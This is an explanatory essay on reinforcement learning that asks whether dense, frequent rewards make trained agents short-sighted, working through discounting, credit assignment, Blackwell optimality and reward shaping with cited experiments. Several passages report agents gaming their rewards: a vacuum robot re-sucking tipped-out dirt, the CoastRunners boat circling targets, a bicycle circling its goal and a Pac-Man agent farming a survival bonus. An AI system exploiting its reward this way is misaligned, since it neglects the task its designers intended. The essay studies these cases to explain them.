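# Whether Dense, Frequent Rewards Make Trained Agents Short-Horizon

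## What dense rewards and short horizons are

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards in future. The people who set up the training can give a reward once, at the end of a task (a sparse reward), or at many steps along the way (a dense reward). They often choose dense rewards because learning from a single late reward tends to be slow. Some people worry, and others hope, that a program trained this way will come to favour smaller rewards that arrive soon over larger ones that arrive later. Whether it does depends on what "dense" and "short-horizon" mean, and the literature uses both terms in several senses.

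### The vocabulary, with a vacuum cleaner

If a robot vacuum cleaner is the agent, its environment is the flat it cleans, including the furniture and dirt. At every step, say once a second, the robot is in some state (its position, battery charge and the dirt it has found so far) and takes an action, such as driving forward, turning, sucking or heading for the dock. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, for instance one point for each patch of dirt removed. The policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes deterministic policies, which map each state to one action, from stochastic policies, which give each action a probability.

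A reward scores one moment. Training pushes up something longer, the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later rewards weighted less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + … = Σ_{k≥0} γ^k R_{t+k+1}

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a patch of dirt removed at the next step counts in full, one removed a step later counts 0.9, and one removed ten steps after the first counts 0.35. The value function gives the expected return from a given state under a given policy. A hallway next to a filthy kitchen has a higher value under a policy that sends the agent into the kitchen than under one that keeps it circling the coat stand.

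According to Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ keeps the return finite in a task that never ends, and it puts more weight on early rewards, which encourages the agent to reach its goal quickly. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and such an agent is usually called "myopic".

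How far ahead does a given γ let an agent look? The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), and researchers use that sum as a rule of thumb for the planning horizon. A γ of 0.9 gives 10 steps, 0.99 gives 100 and 0.998 gives 500. (Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, list 0.998 as 512 steps, because they chose their factors to double the horizon each time and then rounded them.)

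The rule is rough because rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, rewards more than 100 steps away hold about 37% of the total weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the horizon more strictly, as the smallest number of steps beyond which the remaining weight is no more than a chosen share of the total. With a share of 5%, the horizon for γ = 0.99 is 299 steps. Horizons are also measured in steps, not seconds. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning*, a γ of 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second gives a horizon of two seconds. If each step is instead one turn of a conversation, the same γ gives a horizon of twenty turns.

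### Three meanings of "dense"

In the plain sense, dense rewards are rewards that come frequently. A cleaning robot with dense rewards gets a point for each patch of dirt it cleans, while one with a sparse reward gets it only when the whole flat is clean. This sense matters for the worry that agents will favor near rewards, because the agent can collect small rewards before it reaches the large one.

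"Dense" can also mean finely graded. The robot receives one score at the end of the run, but the score is the percentage of floor cleaned rather than a pass or fail. Work on language models often uses the word this way. *LambdaPO* (2026), for example, uses "dense" to describe a score for how much of a model's reasoning overlaps with a reference solution. That score covers the whole answer, so there is no series of rewards in which the model could learn to favor earlier ones over later ones.

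Replacing a pass-fail reward with a graded one may change little by itself. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reran its training of a three-billion-parameter model, replacing an exact-match test on the final answer with a graded word-overlap score and changing nothing else. The two versions averaged 48.2 and 48.0 over five question-answering benchmarks.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, found a larger effect in simulated retail customer service, and their design is useful because it separates grading from timing. In each run, they collected one batch of attempts and trained every variant on it. Replacing a pass/fail reward with a graded score of the final database raised their main held-out score from 0.484 to 0.563, and a version with only three levels kept 96% of the gain. Their explanation is that when every attempt in a group fails, partial marks give training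 something to compare and a pass/fail reward does not.

They then kept the graded score but assigned credit turn by turn, according to the progress each turn made. The result fell to 0.510, below the untrained model's 0.522. In 98% of attempts, the measurable progress came from a single turn, the final write to the database, so the nominally turn-by-turn reward credited only that write and not the look-ups that made it possible. The comparison covers one training update, so it is weak evidence of how a fully trained agent would behave, but it shows that calling a reward dense does not fully describe an experiment.

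Rewards can also be dense in information. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding the same constant to every reward removes sparsity. If the robot gets an extra point every second whatever it does, its best policy doesn't change and its learning problem is no easier. (This holds when every run has the same length or goes on forever. If the robot can end the run by docking, a constant bonus gives it a reason to stay out.) A reward that grows as the robot gets closer to the dirt also arrives at every step, but it does make learning easier. Arumugam and colleagues measure the difference with the mutual information I(A; Z | S), which is how much the choice of action A in state S reveals about the return Z that follows. If this quantity is close to zero for every policy the agent might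 start with, they call the task information-sparse, however often rewards arrive.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) supports the same point with an experiment. It compared two reward functions that both assigned a reward to every state, and the one that left the available actions nearly equal in value performed much worse.

### Four meanings of "short-horizon"

**A discounted objective.** An agent can favour near payoffs because its γ is low, in which case it is correctly maximising its discounted objective. Samiei and colleagues give a minimal example, a fork where the left branch pays 10 immediately and the right branch pays 200 four steps later. The right branch is worth 200γ⁴, which is 5.12 at γ = 0.4, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 131.22 at γ = 0.9, so it becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.47. The sign of this cause is that the agent's preferred branch changes when only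 γ is changed.

An agent that takes the near payoff is not necessarily short-sighted. In a second fork from the same paper, the left branch again pays 10, while the right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. Going right is best only for γ between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted agent goes left because it discounts the 50 too heavily, and a very far-sighted one goes left because it counts the loss that follows. Hutter notes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that every effective horizon is too short for some task, so no γ below 1 is safe for every purpose.

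Suppose the robot also mops, and has to fill its water tank at the dock ten minutes before the mopping earns any reward. Its γ is high enough for the late reward to count almost in full, yet it never learns to fill the tank because the learning procedure fails at **credit assignment**, which means tracing a reward back to the actions that led to it. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most methods rely on recency, reinforcing whatever the agent did shortly before the reward, whether or not it was the cause.

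The survey also separates delay from sparsity, which the literature often conflates. Delay means that actions have their consequences later, even if they have them all the time, while sparsity means that actions rarely affect the outcome. A task can therefore give a reward at every step and still include an action whose result arrives much later. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) measures the difficulty of such delays by "credit assignment length", the smallest number of steps of reward that must be added up before the best action looks better than the others.

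An experimenter can test for this failure by keeping γ fixed and lengthening the delay between the action and its result. An agent with this failure behaves patiently when the delay is short but not when it is long, even though patience would still earn it a higher return at that γ. A better credit-assignment method should fix the behaviour, but it would not help an agent whose γ is so low that the near payoff is the correct choice.

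**Reward farming.** The robot discovers that it can tip out its dustbin and suck up the same dirt again. Suppose this loop earns one point per step on average, indefinitely, while finishing the flat earns 50 points and ends the run. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth 10 points, so the robot does better to finish. Raising γ to 0.99 lengthens its horizon and makes the loop worth 100, so it does better to farm. The fault lies in the reward, so a longer horizon will not cure farming, even though it looks like impatience. Farming shows up as rising reward while the number of finished tasks stalls or falls. The intermediate rewards in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* all came out negative, a precaution that kept any intermediate step from being more attractive than the goal.

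The last meaning is **a short-sighted policy in new situations**, after training is over. To test for this, a developer trains the robot on frequent points in one flat, freezes the policy, and moves it to another flat where a small near payoff competes with a larger later one. The developer runs the same test on an otherwise identical robot trained only on an end-of-run reward. If the first robot takes the near payoff and the second does not, the habit has carried over. The developer also has to check that the first robot could have reached the later payoff, since a robot that can't find its way around the new flat will miss it too. People who suspect that dense rewards give a system a short-sighted disposition mean this kind of behaviour, which reward curves from training can't confirm or rule out.

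### Why people ask

Engineers worry that agents will give up long-run performance for immediate reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a drone that serves as a flying base station for phone users. Hovering over a dense crowd earns a high reward immediately, but the battery is low, and a drone that stays may lose power and fail the mission. Flying off to recharge lowers reward in the short term but may earn more in total. If frequent rewards made agents stay over the crowd, a very common way of speeding up training would have the hidden drawback of worse long-run performance.

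Some safety researchers would welcome the same effect. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that an agent which maximises only its present reward has no incentive to carry out long-term plans, and so may be less prone to misbehaviour that brings reward only after many steps. Dakara and abramdemski, in an entry on myopia on the forum LessWrong, list "reduced instrumental incentives" among the properties of such agents, meaning they have less reason to seek resources or influence for later use. The 2018 paper acknowledges the drawbacks that the person giving the rewards has to work out which actions will turn out well and that the agent has less scope for ingenuity.

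But these proposals make agents short-sighted through the objective, not through how often they give rewards. *MONA* (2025), a method that deliberately trains agents this way, describes its optimisation as equivalent to setting γ = 0. If an agent is rewarded at every step but γ stays at 0.998, the objective still has a 500-step horizon, so anyone relying on dense rewards alone for safety would need evidence that the trained policy turns out short-sighted anyway.

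### What a fair test has to hold fixed

Researchers can attribute short-sightedness to dense rewards only if their experiment varies the timing of rewards and keeps the task, the best policy and the discount factor the same. Most comparisons change at least one of those three.

It is easy to change the task by accident when varying how often rewards occur. Samiei and colleagues placed rewards in two clusters on a grid and found that larger discount factors worked better as they cut the number per cluster from 20 to 2. With fewer rewards to collect, the agent has longer walks between them, so the task itself requires more foresight. Scattering the same 40 rewards more widely had a similar effect, moving the best horizon from about 16 steps to about 32. These results show which γ suits each layout, but not whether frequent rewards make an agent short-sighted at a given γ.

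If changing the rewards also changes the best policy, an agent that behaves differently may simply have learned its new task well. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) shows how to avoid this with three grid worlds that share the same layout, rules of movement and best route. One gives a reward only at the goal, one adds small rewards that help learning, and one adds small rewards that hurt it. (In that paper, "myopic" describes exploration in which an agent mostly repeats the best action it knows and occasionally tries a random one.) Potential-based shaping is a general way to add rewards without changing the best policy. It assigns a score to each state and adds the discounted change in that score to the reward.

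*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), which calls the effect of reward density on reasoning an open question, compared language models trained on a travel-planning task with rewards ranging from dense to success-only. The training data, base models and hyperparameters were the same for each reward, which rules out many confounds but does not by itself guarantee that each reward favours the same plan.

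Comparisons between dense and final-only rewards also depend on whether the models are given equal updates, tokens or training time. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a reward for each segment of a solution. They estimated each reward by sampling continuations from that point and counting how many reached the right answer. After equal numbers of training updates, this model was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one rewarded only for final answers. It was 7.8 points less accurate at equal training time and 14.3 points less accurate at equal numbers of generated tokens. The gap at equal tokens arose mostly because the model had far less training, not because step rewards had damaged its reasoning. Sampling used 91% of its tokens, so it received only 50 updates, compared with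 584 for the other model. Accuracy on mathematics problems also doesn't measure short-sightedness. Testing for that requires a choice between a small payoff now and a larger one later, with an agent able to reach either.

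## Theory: how frequent rewards and discounting combine

Suppose an agent has to commit to one of two routes. Option A pays 1 point at each of the next 20 steps. Option B pays nothing until the twentieth step and then pays 40. The agent knows both schedules, so it has nothing to learn, and only its objective decides which route it takes. With the first step counted in full, the two options are worth

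A = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^19 = (1 − γ^20)/(1 − γ)

B = 40γ^19

At γ = 0.9, A is worth 8.8 and B is worth 5.4, so an agent that correctly maximises its discounted return chooses A and ends up with the smaller total reward. At γ = 0.95, A is worth 12.8 and B is worth 15.1, so the agent chooses B. The choice switches at a γ of about 0.937, which is a horizon of about 16 steps.

Suppose instead that A's 20 points arrive as a single reward at step 20, the same step as B's reward. Discounting then shrinks both rewards equally, so B is worth twice as much as A at every γ above 0.

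| γ | A, 1 point a step | A, one sum at step 20 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 0.95 | 12.8 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| 0.99 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 33.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

So rewarding A frequently changes the agent's choice only when γ is below about 0.937. At γ = 1 it has no effect, because the agent compares 20 with 40.

Frequent rewards can also favor the better route. If B gives 2 points a step and A gives 1, B has the higher discounted return at every γ, including 0. The frequent rewards in the first version made the agent impatient because they were on the worse route.

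The γ an agent needs to prefer B depends on how long it must wait for B's reward. If A pays 1 point a step for 200 steps and B pays 400 at the end, the γ at which the agent switches from A to B rises to about 0.994, a horizon of about 160 steps. An agent with γ = 0.99, a common setting, would take B in the short version and A in the long one.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated this kind of choice in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. Their agent had an exact model of its small environment. One action always gave an immediate reward of 4, while the other gave 1,000, but only after the agent had chosen it six times in a row. Over 200 steps, the agent took the immediate reward every time when γ was 0.4 or lower, and collected 792 points. When γ was 0.6 or higher, it collected 33,000. At 0.5 it chose inconsistently between the two actions.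 Lamont and colleagues attribute this to the planner, which estimates the value of each plan by random sampling.

The planner's imprecision was probably already causing the short-sighted behaviour at γ = 0.4. If the large reward comes on every sixth step, as the totals imply, the patient policy is worth 10.3 at γ = 0.4 and the impatient one 6.7, and the patient policy is better from about γ = 0.36. So even in a toy world without learning, a discounted objective and an imprecise planner can each produce the same short-sighted behaviour.

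### Blackwell optimality and the myopic discount factor

In the two-option example, the best choice stops changing once γ passes a threshold. Blackwell optimality generalizes this idea. A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some γ* below 1 such that no other policy does better, from any state, at any γ from γ* up to 1. Every task with a finite number of states and actions has at least one such policy. In the example, the policy that takes B is Blackwell optimal, with γ* about 0.937.

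*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019), which is labelled a work in progress, uses this threshold to define myopia. An agent with γ = 0 behaves optimally by its own objective. Denis argues that people call it myopic because they are comparing it with a better standard, which he takes to be the Blackwell-optimal policy. He therefore defines any γ below γ* as myopic, along with any policy learned with it. By this definition, a γ of 0.9 can be myopic in one task but not in another.

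He illustrates this with a corridor. An agent at one end can stay there and collect a small reward ε at every step forever, or it can walk H steps to the other end, earning nothing on the way, and then collect a reward of 1 at every step forever. Staying is worth ε/(1 − γ) and walking is worth γ^H/(1 − γ), so the agent stays whenever ε > γ^H, which means whenever γ is below the H-th root of ε.

With ε = 0.01, γ has to exceed 0.955 for the agent to go to the far end of a 100-step corridor, and 0.995 for a 1,000-step corridor. Making the near reward ten times smaller only lowers the 100-step threshold to 0.933. With no near reward, the agent goes to the far end for any γ above 0. A tiny reward at every step can therefore be enough to make an agent short-sighted under a discount factor that would otherwise be harmless.

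To choose a safe γ for such a corridor, a designer has to know its length and the size of both rewards. Denis proves that knowing only two of these three isn't enough, because whatever γ the designer picks, some corridor fits the two known facts and makes that γ too low. This sharpens Hutter's point that no γ below 1 is safe for every purpose. Each finite task has a γ that is high enough, but the designer may need to already know a good deal about the task to find it.

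A γ above the threshold doesn't guarantee the right behaviour either. Just above γ*, the best policy and the short-sighted one have almost the same value, so a learner that accepts small errors may settle for either. Denis tested this on a similar task with delayed Q-learning, an algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. With γ less than one ten-billionth above γ*, which was about 0.847, all five runs settled on the near reward after about 26 billion samples each. With γ = 0.85, all five learned to go to the far reward, although they needed about 100 billion samples. Going to the far reward was optimal in both cases, so the failures in the first set came from the learner.

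Blackwell optimality also takes the reward function as given. The vacuum cleaner that farms reward from its own dustbin follows the Blackwell-optimal policy, because farming yields the highest discounted return at every γ above 0.98. By Denis's definition, the robot that finishes cleaning the flat at γ = 0.9 is the myopic one.

Denis also states a general version of the two-option example's result, that the order of rewards doesn't affect a policy's value at γ = 1. In a task that ends, this is true because a sum doesn't depend on its order. In a task that never ends, Denis compares policies by their average reward per step, and the claim requires a limit on the reordering, because pushing rewards further and further back could spread them out and lower the average.

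### Why practitioners lower γ anyway

A high enough γ removes this kind of short-sightedness, but engineers often keep γ further from 1 than they could because a longer horizon makes learning harder, partly by making the return noisier. If each reward has independent random variation with variance σ², the return has variance σ²/(1 − γ²), which is about 5σ² at γ = 0.9 and about 50σ² at γ = 0.99. With more variance, the learner needs more data to tell a good action from a bad one, especially when unrelated rewards arrive between an action and its consequence.

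Lowering γ can greatly improve long-run results. Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, trained a program to play Tetris, where the score is the number of lines removed. A line counts the same whenever the player removes it, so the natural γ is 1. Their program used approximate value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimated value function that is too simple to fit the true one exactly. With γ = 1, it removed about 4,000 lines a game. With γ between 0.84 and 0.88, which gives a horizon of six to eight steps, it removed slightly more than 20,000.

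They explain this by splitting the loss into two parts. If the true discount factor is γ and the program trains with a lower one, β, the loss is at most

R · (γ − β)/((1 − β)(1 − γ)) + R · 2βε/(1 − β)³

where R is the largest reward and ε measures how badly the value estimates fit. The first part is the cost of caring less about the future. It equals R times the difference between the two horizons, 1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − β). The second part is the cost of imprecise value estimates, and it grows very quickly as β approaches 1. In an example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, training at the true discount factor gives a bound of 18R, while training at about 0.77 brings it down to about 7R.

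Petrik and Scherrer then show that this explanation is incomplete, because the second part greatly overstates the real error when β is close to 1. They offer another explanation, based on how often rewards come. A Tetris player needs 2.5 pieces on average to complete a line, so most moves earn nothing, but the value estimates can be wrong at every move. Lowering γ therefore removes a lot of error and gives up only a little reward.

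This doesn't show that sparse rewards make a low γ safer, because it doesn't compare two schedules with the same total reward. "Sparse" here means fewer rewards of the same size, so there is less future reward to lose. In the two-option example, making the rewards for A and B rare didn't change their totals. The bound is also weak for Tetris, so the Tetris scores are better evidence than the theory behind them. Assuming an effective γ of 0.99, the bound predicts a benefit only when ε reaches about 0.4, and a program that gave every position the same value would already achieve 0.5.

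Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, give a different reason to lower γ, which is to reduce overfitting. Their agent estimates how the world works from limited observations, then computes the best policy for that estimated world. The loss is how much worse this policy does in the real world than the best possible policy, with both scored at the true discount factor.

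The central step in their argument is to count the policies that could be the best one in at least one world, with the states, actions and rewards held fixed. At γ = 0 there is only one (barring ties), because the agent takes the highest immediate reward wherever it leads. As γ rises, the set can grow but never shrink, and for γ close enough to 1 it contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 2 actions and 10 states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner choosing from a larger set has more chances to pick a policy that looks good only because the estimated world is wrong, just as a flexible curve can fit the noise in a handful of data points.

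With probability at least 1 − p, their bound on the loss is

R · (γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) · √( log(2|S||A||Π_γ|/p) / 2n )

Here γ_eval is the true discount factor, γ is the one used for planning, |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be best, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The first term is the same as in the Tetris analysis. It falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval, while the second term rises with γ and shrinks with more data. Their sum is usually lowest at an intermediate γ, which moves towards γ_eval as n grows.

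This bound is too loose to use for setting γ. In a world with 10 states, 2 actions and γ_eval = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100R, but with 20 observations of each action, a planning γ of 0.9 and p = 0.05, the bound is more than 170R. The relationship it predicts between γ and loss does appear in experiments, though. Jiang and colleagues generated random worlds of this size and plotted the loss against γ. As γ rose, performance kept improving in the estimated world, but in the real world it improved and then got worse. The best γ was higher when the agent had more data.

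*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the set of possibly optimal policies appears to grow gradually with γ. This matters because a sudden jump would make γ a poor control. *POMRL* (2022) found that good prior knowledge of how the world works, like more data, lowers the loss and raises the best γ.

Another reason to lower γ is that the agent may not see the whole situation. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, divide the loss into a bias, from planning over too short a horizon in a perfectly known world, and a variance, from planning in an inaccurate one. They generated 10,000 random worlds with ten states each, then merged states so that the agent could tell fewer of them apart. The γ needed for the best available policy tended to fall as more states were merged. When all ten looked the same,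 γ = 0 was enough, because the agent could only choose the action with the highest average reward.

They also trained agents on CartPole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up, up to 500. They used five values of γ from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of noise in the agent's readings, with ten agents for each combination. Without noise, the longest horizon did best. With moderate noise, a shorter horizon could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. Ten agents per setting is a modest sample, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from lower bias and how much from easier learning.

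This makes it harder to treat a low γ as evidence that an agent is short-sighted. An agent trained with a low γ has an objective that favours near-term rewards, but it may still collect more reward over the long run than an agent trained with the true γ, if the second agent learned its objective badly.

### When a low γ costs little

The long-run worth of an action is the reward it earns now plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. An agent with γ = 0 ignores the value of the next state. It loses nothing if the action with the highest immediate reward also has the highest long-run worth, which is always true when the discounted value of the next state is the same for every action.

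Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, studied features of a task that limit the cost of a short horizon when the agent knows the world exactly. ("MDP" stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards.) Lefebvre and Durand build on one of their results, which uses two measurements. The action variation, δ, is how much the agent's choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state, from 0 for no influence to 2 for complete control. The value variation, κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states. The cost of planning at γ when the threshold is γ* is at most

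(δ/2) · κ · (γ* − γ) / ( (1 − γ*)(1 − γ*(1 − δ/2)) )

The loss is zero if either δ or κ is zero. With γ* = 0.9, γ = 0.5 and κ = 1, the upper limit on the loss falls from 4 when δ is 2 to about 0.4 when δ is 0.02. A recommendation system, for example, can safely treat each recommendation as a separate problem if today's recommendation has no effect on how people respond to future ones. This reasoning doesn't apply if recommendations change what people want later.

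In the other case, immediate rewards already track long-run value. When B gave 2 points a step, the better route had the higher reward from the first step, so the agent didn't need to look further. Dense rewards like these make a low γ less harmful.

Frequent rewards alone don't let an agent with γ = 0 choose good actions. CartPole gives a reward of 1 at every step whichever way the agent pushes, so to this agent both actions look equally good until the pole has fallen. An agent has to value future rewards to prefer the action that keeps the pole up longer.

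### Reward tweaking

A designer who has to use a low γ could try to change the rewards so that they track long-run value. Heuristic-guided learning does this with an existing estimate of the value function. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) instead learns a replacement reward from the agent's experience. It considers fixed-length tasks where people care about the undiscounted total reward but the algorithm only works well with a lower γ.

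They first prove that a suitable reward exists. For any γ, there is a replacement reward whose best discounted policy is also best for the original total. One way to construct it is to add (1 − γ) times the expected undiscounted value of the next state, assuming the best policy from there on:

new reward = old reward + (1 − γ) · v*(next state)

On route B in the two-option example, with γ = 0.9, this adds 4 points at each of the first 19 steps and leaves the 40 points at the end unchanged. The route's discounted value is then exactly 40, its true total. In this case, adding frequent rewards makes the agent more patient at the same γ. However, this method requires knowing v*, which amounts to having already solved the task.

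A second construction avoids this by dividing the reward at step t by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, B's reward of 40 becomes 296, and discounting brings it back to 40. Every run's discounted return then equals its original total, so the new reward ranks all runs correctly. But cancelling the discount also brings back the noise of a long horizon. In both constructions, the reward generally has to depend on the time as well as the state, so the agent needs information about how much time is left.

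An agent with γ = 0 can't learn the full ranking. Suppose first move A leads to a state where the agent can then earn 2 or lose 1, while first move B earns 1 and ends the run. The correct order of the three runs is 2, 1, −1. With γ = 0, the agent values A only by its immediate reward, so it can't rank one run that starts with A above B and the other below. It can still find the best policy if the reward for A is high enough and the next reward leads it to choose the 2.

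Tessler and Mannor illustrate the first construction in a grid world. The agent loses 1 point per step, or half a point per step in a puddle in the middle, until it reaches the goal. The best route totals −6.5. With γ below about 0.7, an ordinary agent stays in the puddle and ends with −11. When they computed the new reward for such a low γ, even an agent that looked only one step ahead walked to the goal.

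For harder tasks, they train the new reward alongside the policy:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores its runs with the original rewards.
2. The program takes pairs of fragments from these runs and checks which had the higher undiscounted total.
3. It adjusts a neural network, which produces the new reward, so that the better fragment also has the higher discounted total.
4. The agent trains on the new reward, produces more runs, and the cycle repeats.

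They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright at each of up to 1,000 steps. They used TD3, a standard learning algorithm for controlling simulated robots. They trained five agents for each method at each of eight values of γ and scored them on total undiscounted reward. The table gives the average and standard deviation.

| γ | Horizon (steps) | Original reward | Tweaked reward |
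|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 ± 63 | 801 ± 510 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 ± 66 | 970 ± 253 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 ± 6 | 2,266 ± 730 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 ± 654 | 2,996 ± 617 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 2,656 ± 369 | 3,097 ± 454 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 ± 246 | 3,405 ± 141 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 ± 106 | 3,161 ± 73 |
| 1 | no limit | 1,474 ± 608 | 1,331 ± 31 |

In the column for the original reward, the robot, the task and the frequency of rewards are the same in every row, and only γ changes. The agent does well at a horizon of 100 or 200 steps and badly at 10 to 33. It also does badly at γ = 1, which Tessler and Mannor attribute to unstable learning, so a poor score in this table can come from a horizon that is too short or too long.

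The tweaked reward helped most at γ = 0.97, where it more than tripled the average score. At 0.9 the average nearly doubled but was only about a quarter of the best result, and scores varied widely between agents. The 6% gain at 0.99 was smaller than the standard deviation of the original agents' scores. At γ = 1 the method didn't help, and Tessler and Mannor don't claim that it fixes unstable learning. The method also needs considerably more computation.

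These results come from one task, Hopper, with only five agents per setting. The gains at low γ are large enough to suggest that a better-designed dense reward can make up for much of the effect of a short horizon, but a learned reward may also be easier to learn from for other reasons, such as being smoother. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with an equally smooth learned reward that carried no information about long-run totals, which Tessler and Mannor didn't run.

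## Theory: when added rewards change the best behaviour

An agent stands in a corridor, three steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Nothing else gives a reward, so the agent may wander for a long time before it finds the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for every step towards the goal, with no penalty for steps back.

The agent can now also earn reward by stepping forward and back for ever, collecting 0.1 on every other step. The two plans are worth

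straight = 0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + γ²

looping = 0.1 + 0.1γ² + 0.1γ⁴ + … = 0.1/(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.9, going straight is worth 1.08 and looping 0.53, so the agent walks to the goal. At γ = 0.99, going straight is worth 1.28 and looping 5.03, so the agent loops and never reaches the goal. Looping becomes the better choice when γ exceeds about 0.958, a horizon of about 24 steps.

In the two-option example, a longer horizon fixed the problem because the frequent rewards stopped after 20 steps. In the corridor, the agent can keep collecting them indefinitely, so raising γ makes the loop more attractive, as it did for the vacuum cleaner that tipped out its own dustbin.

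### Rewards the agent can collect again

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) recounts two well-known cases. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent steering a simulated bicycle for moving closer to a goal. The agent learned to circle the goal at varying distances, earning reward indefinitely without arriving. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and didn't complete the lap. Both agents neglected the task because they had found a way to keep collecting reward, so their neglect isn't evidence of a short horizon.

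Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, give a small example in which the agent never heads for the goal, however far ahead it plans. One state gives a reward of 100 each time the agent enters it, which it can do at every step. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth 1,000 in discounted reward, so the agent stays. They advise keeping repeatable rewards small compared with the goal reward, though the safe size shrinks as γ rises.

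They also trained agents on a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player wins by eating every pellet before a ghost catches it. The agents received a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing. They learned using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value (Q-value) of each action in each state.

| Added reward | Wins after 1,000 games | Wins after 2,500 games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 96.0% |
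| 1 per pellet | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 2.5% | 12.9% |

The player can eat each pellet only once, but it can collect the survival reward as long as it stays alive. With the survival reward, it concentrated on dodging the ghost and neglected the pellets until the ghost caught it. Its win rate was still rising when training stopped, so slower learning may explain part of the gap.

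### Potential-based shaping

The obvious repair for the corridor is to take the bonus back when the agent steps back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, these additions have a discounted sum of

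[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

In the discounted sum of the shaping rewards, the γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the run never ends, γ^T shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). If the run does end, the designer gets the same result by setting the potential of the final state to 0. The agent can't choose where it starts, so the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best or how the others rank.

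In the corridor, let Φ be −0.1 times the number of steps left to the goal, so the starting point has a potential of −0.3. At γ = 0.99, the first step forward adds 0.102 to the reward, and stepping back subtracts 0.097. The table compares the value of each plan with no added reward, with the plain bonus and with the potential-based version.

| Plan | γ | No added reward | Plain bonus | Potential-based |
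|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Looping | 0.9 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Straight | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Looping | 0.99 | 0 | 5.03 | 0.30 |

The potential-based version adds exactly 0.3 to each plan's discounted return, whatever γ is. Even an agent that never leaves the start gets this 0.3. At γ = 0.99, it receives 0.003 per step, which adds up to 0.3 after discounting.

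The condition on the final state matters when a time limit cuts runs short. If the last state keeps its potential, the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) differs from run to run. The agent can then earn more reward by ending in a state with high potential, whether or not it has done the task.

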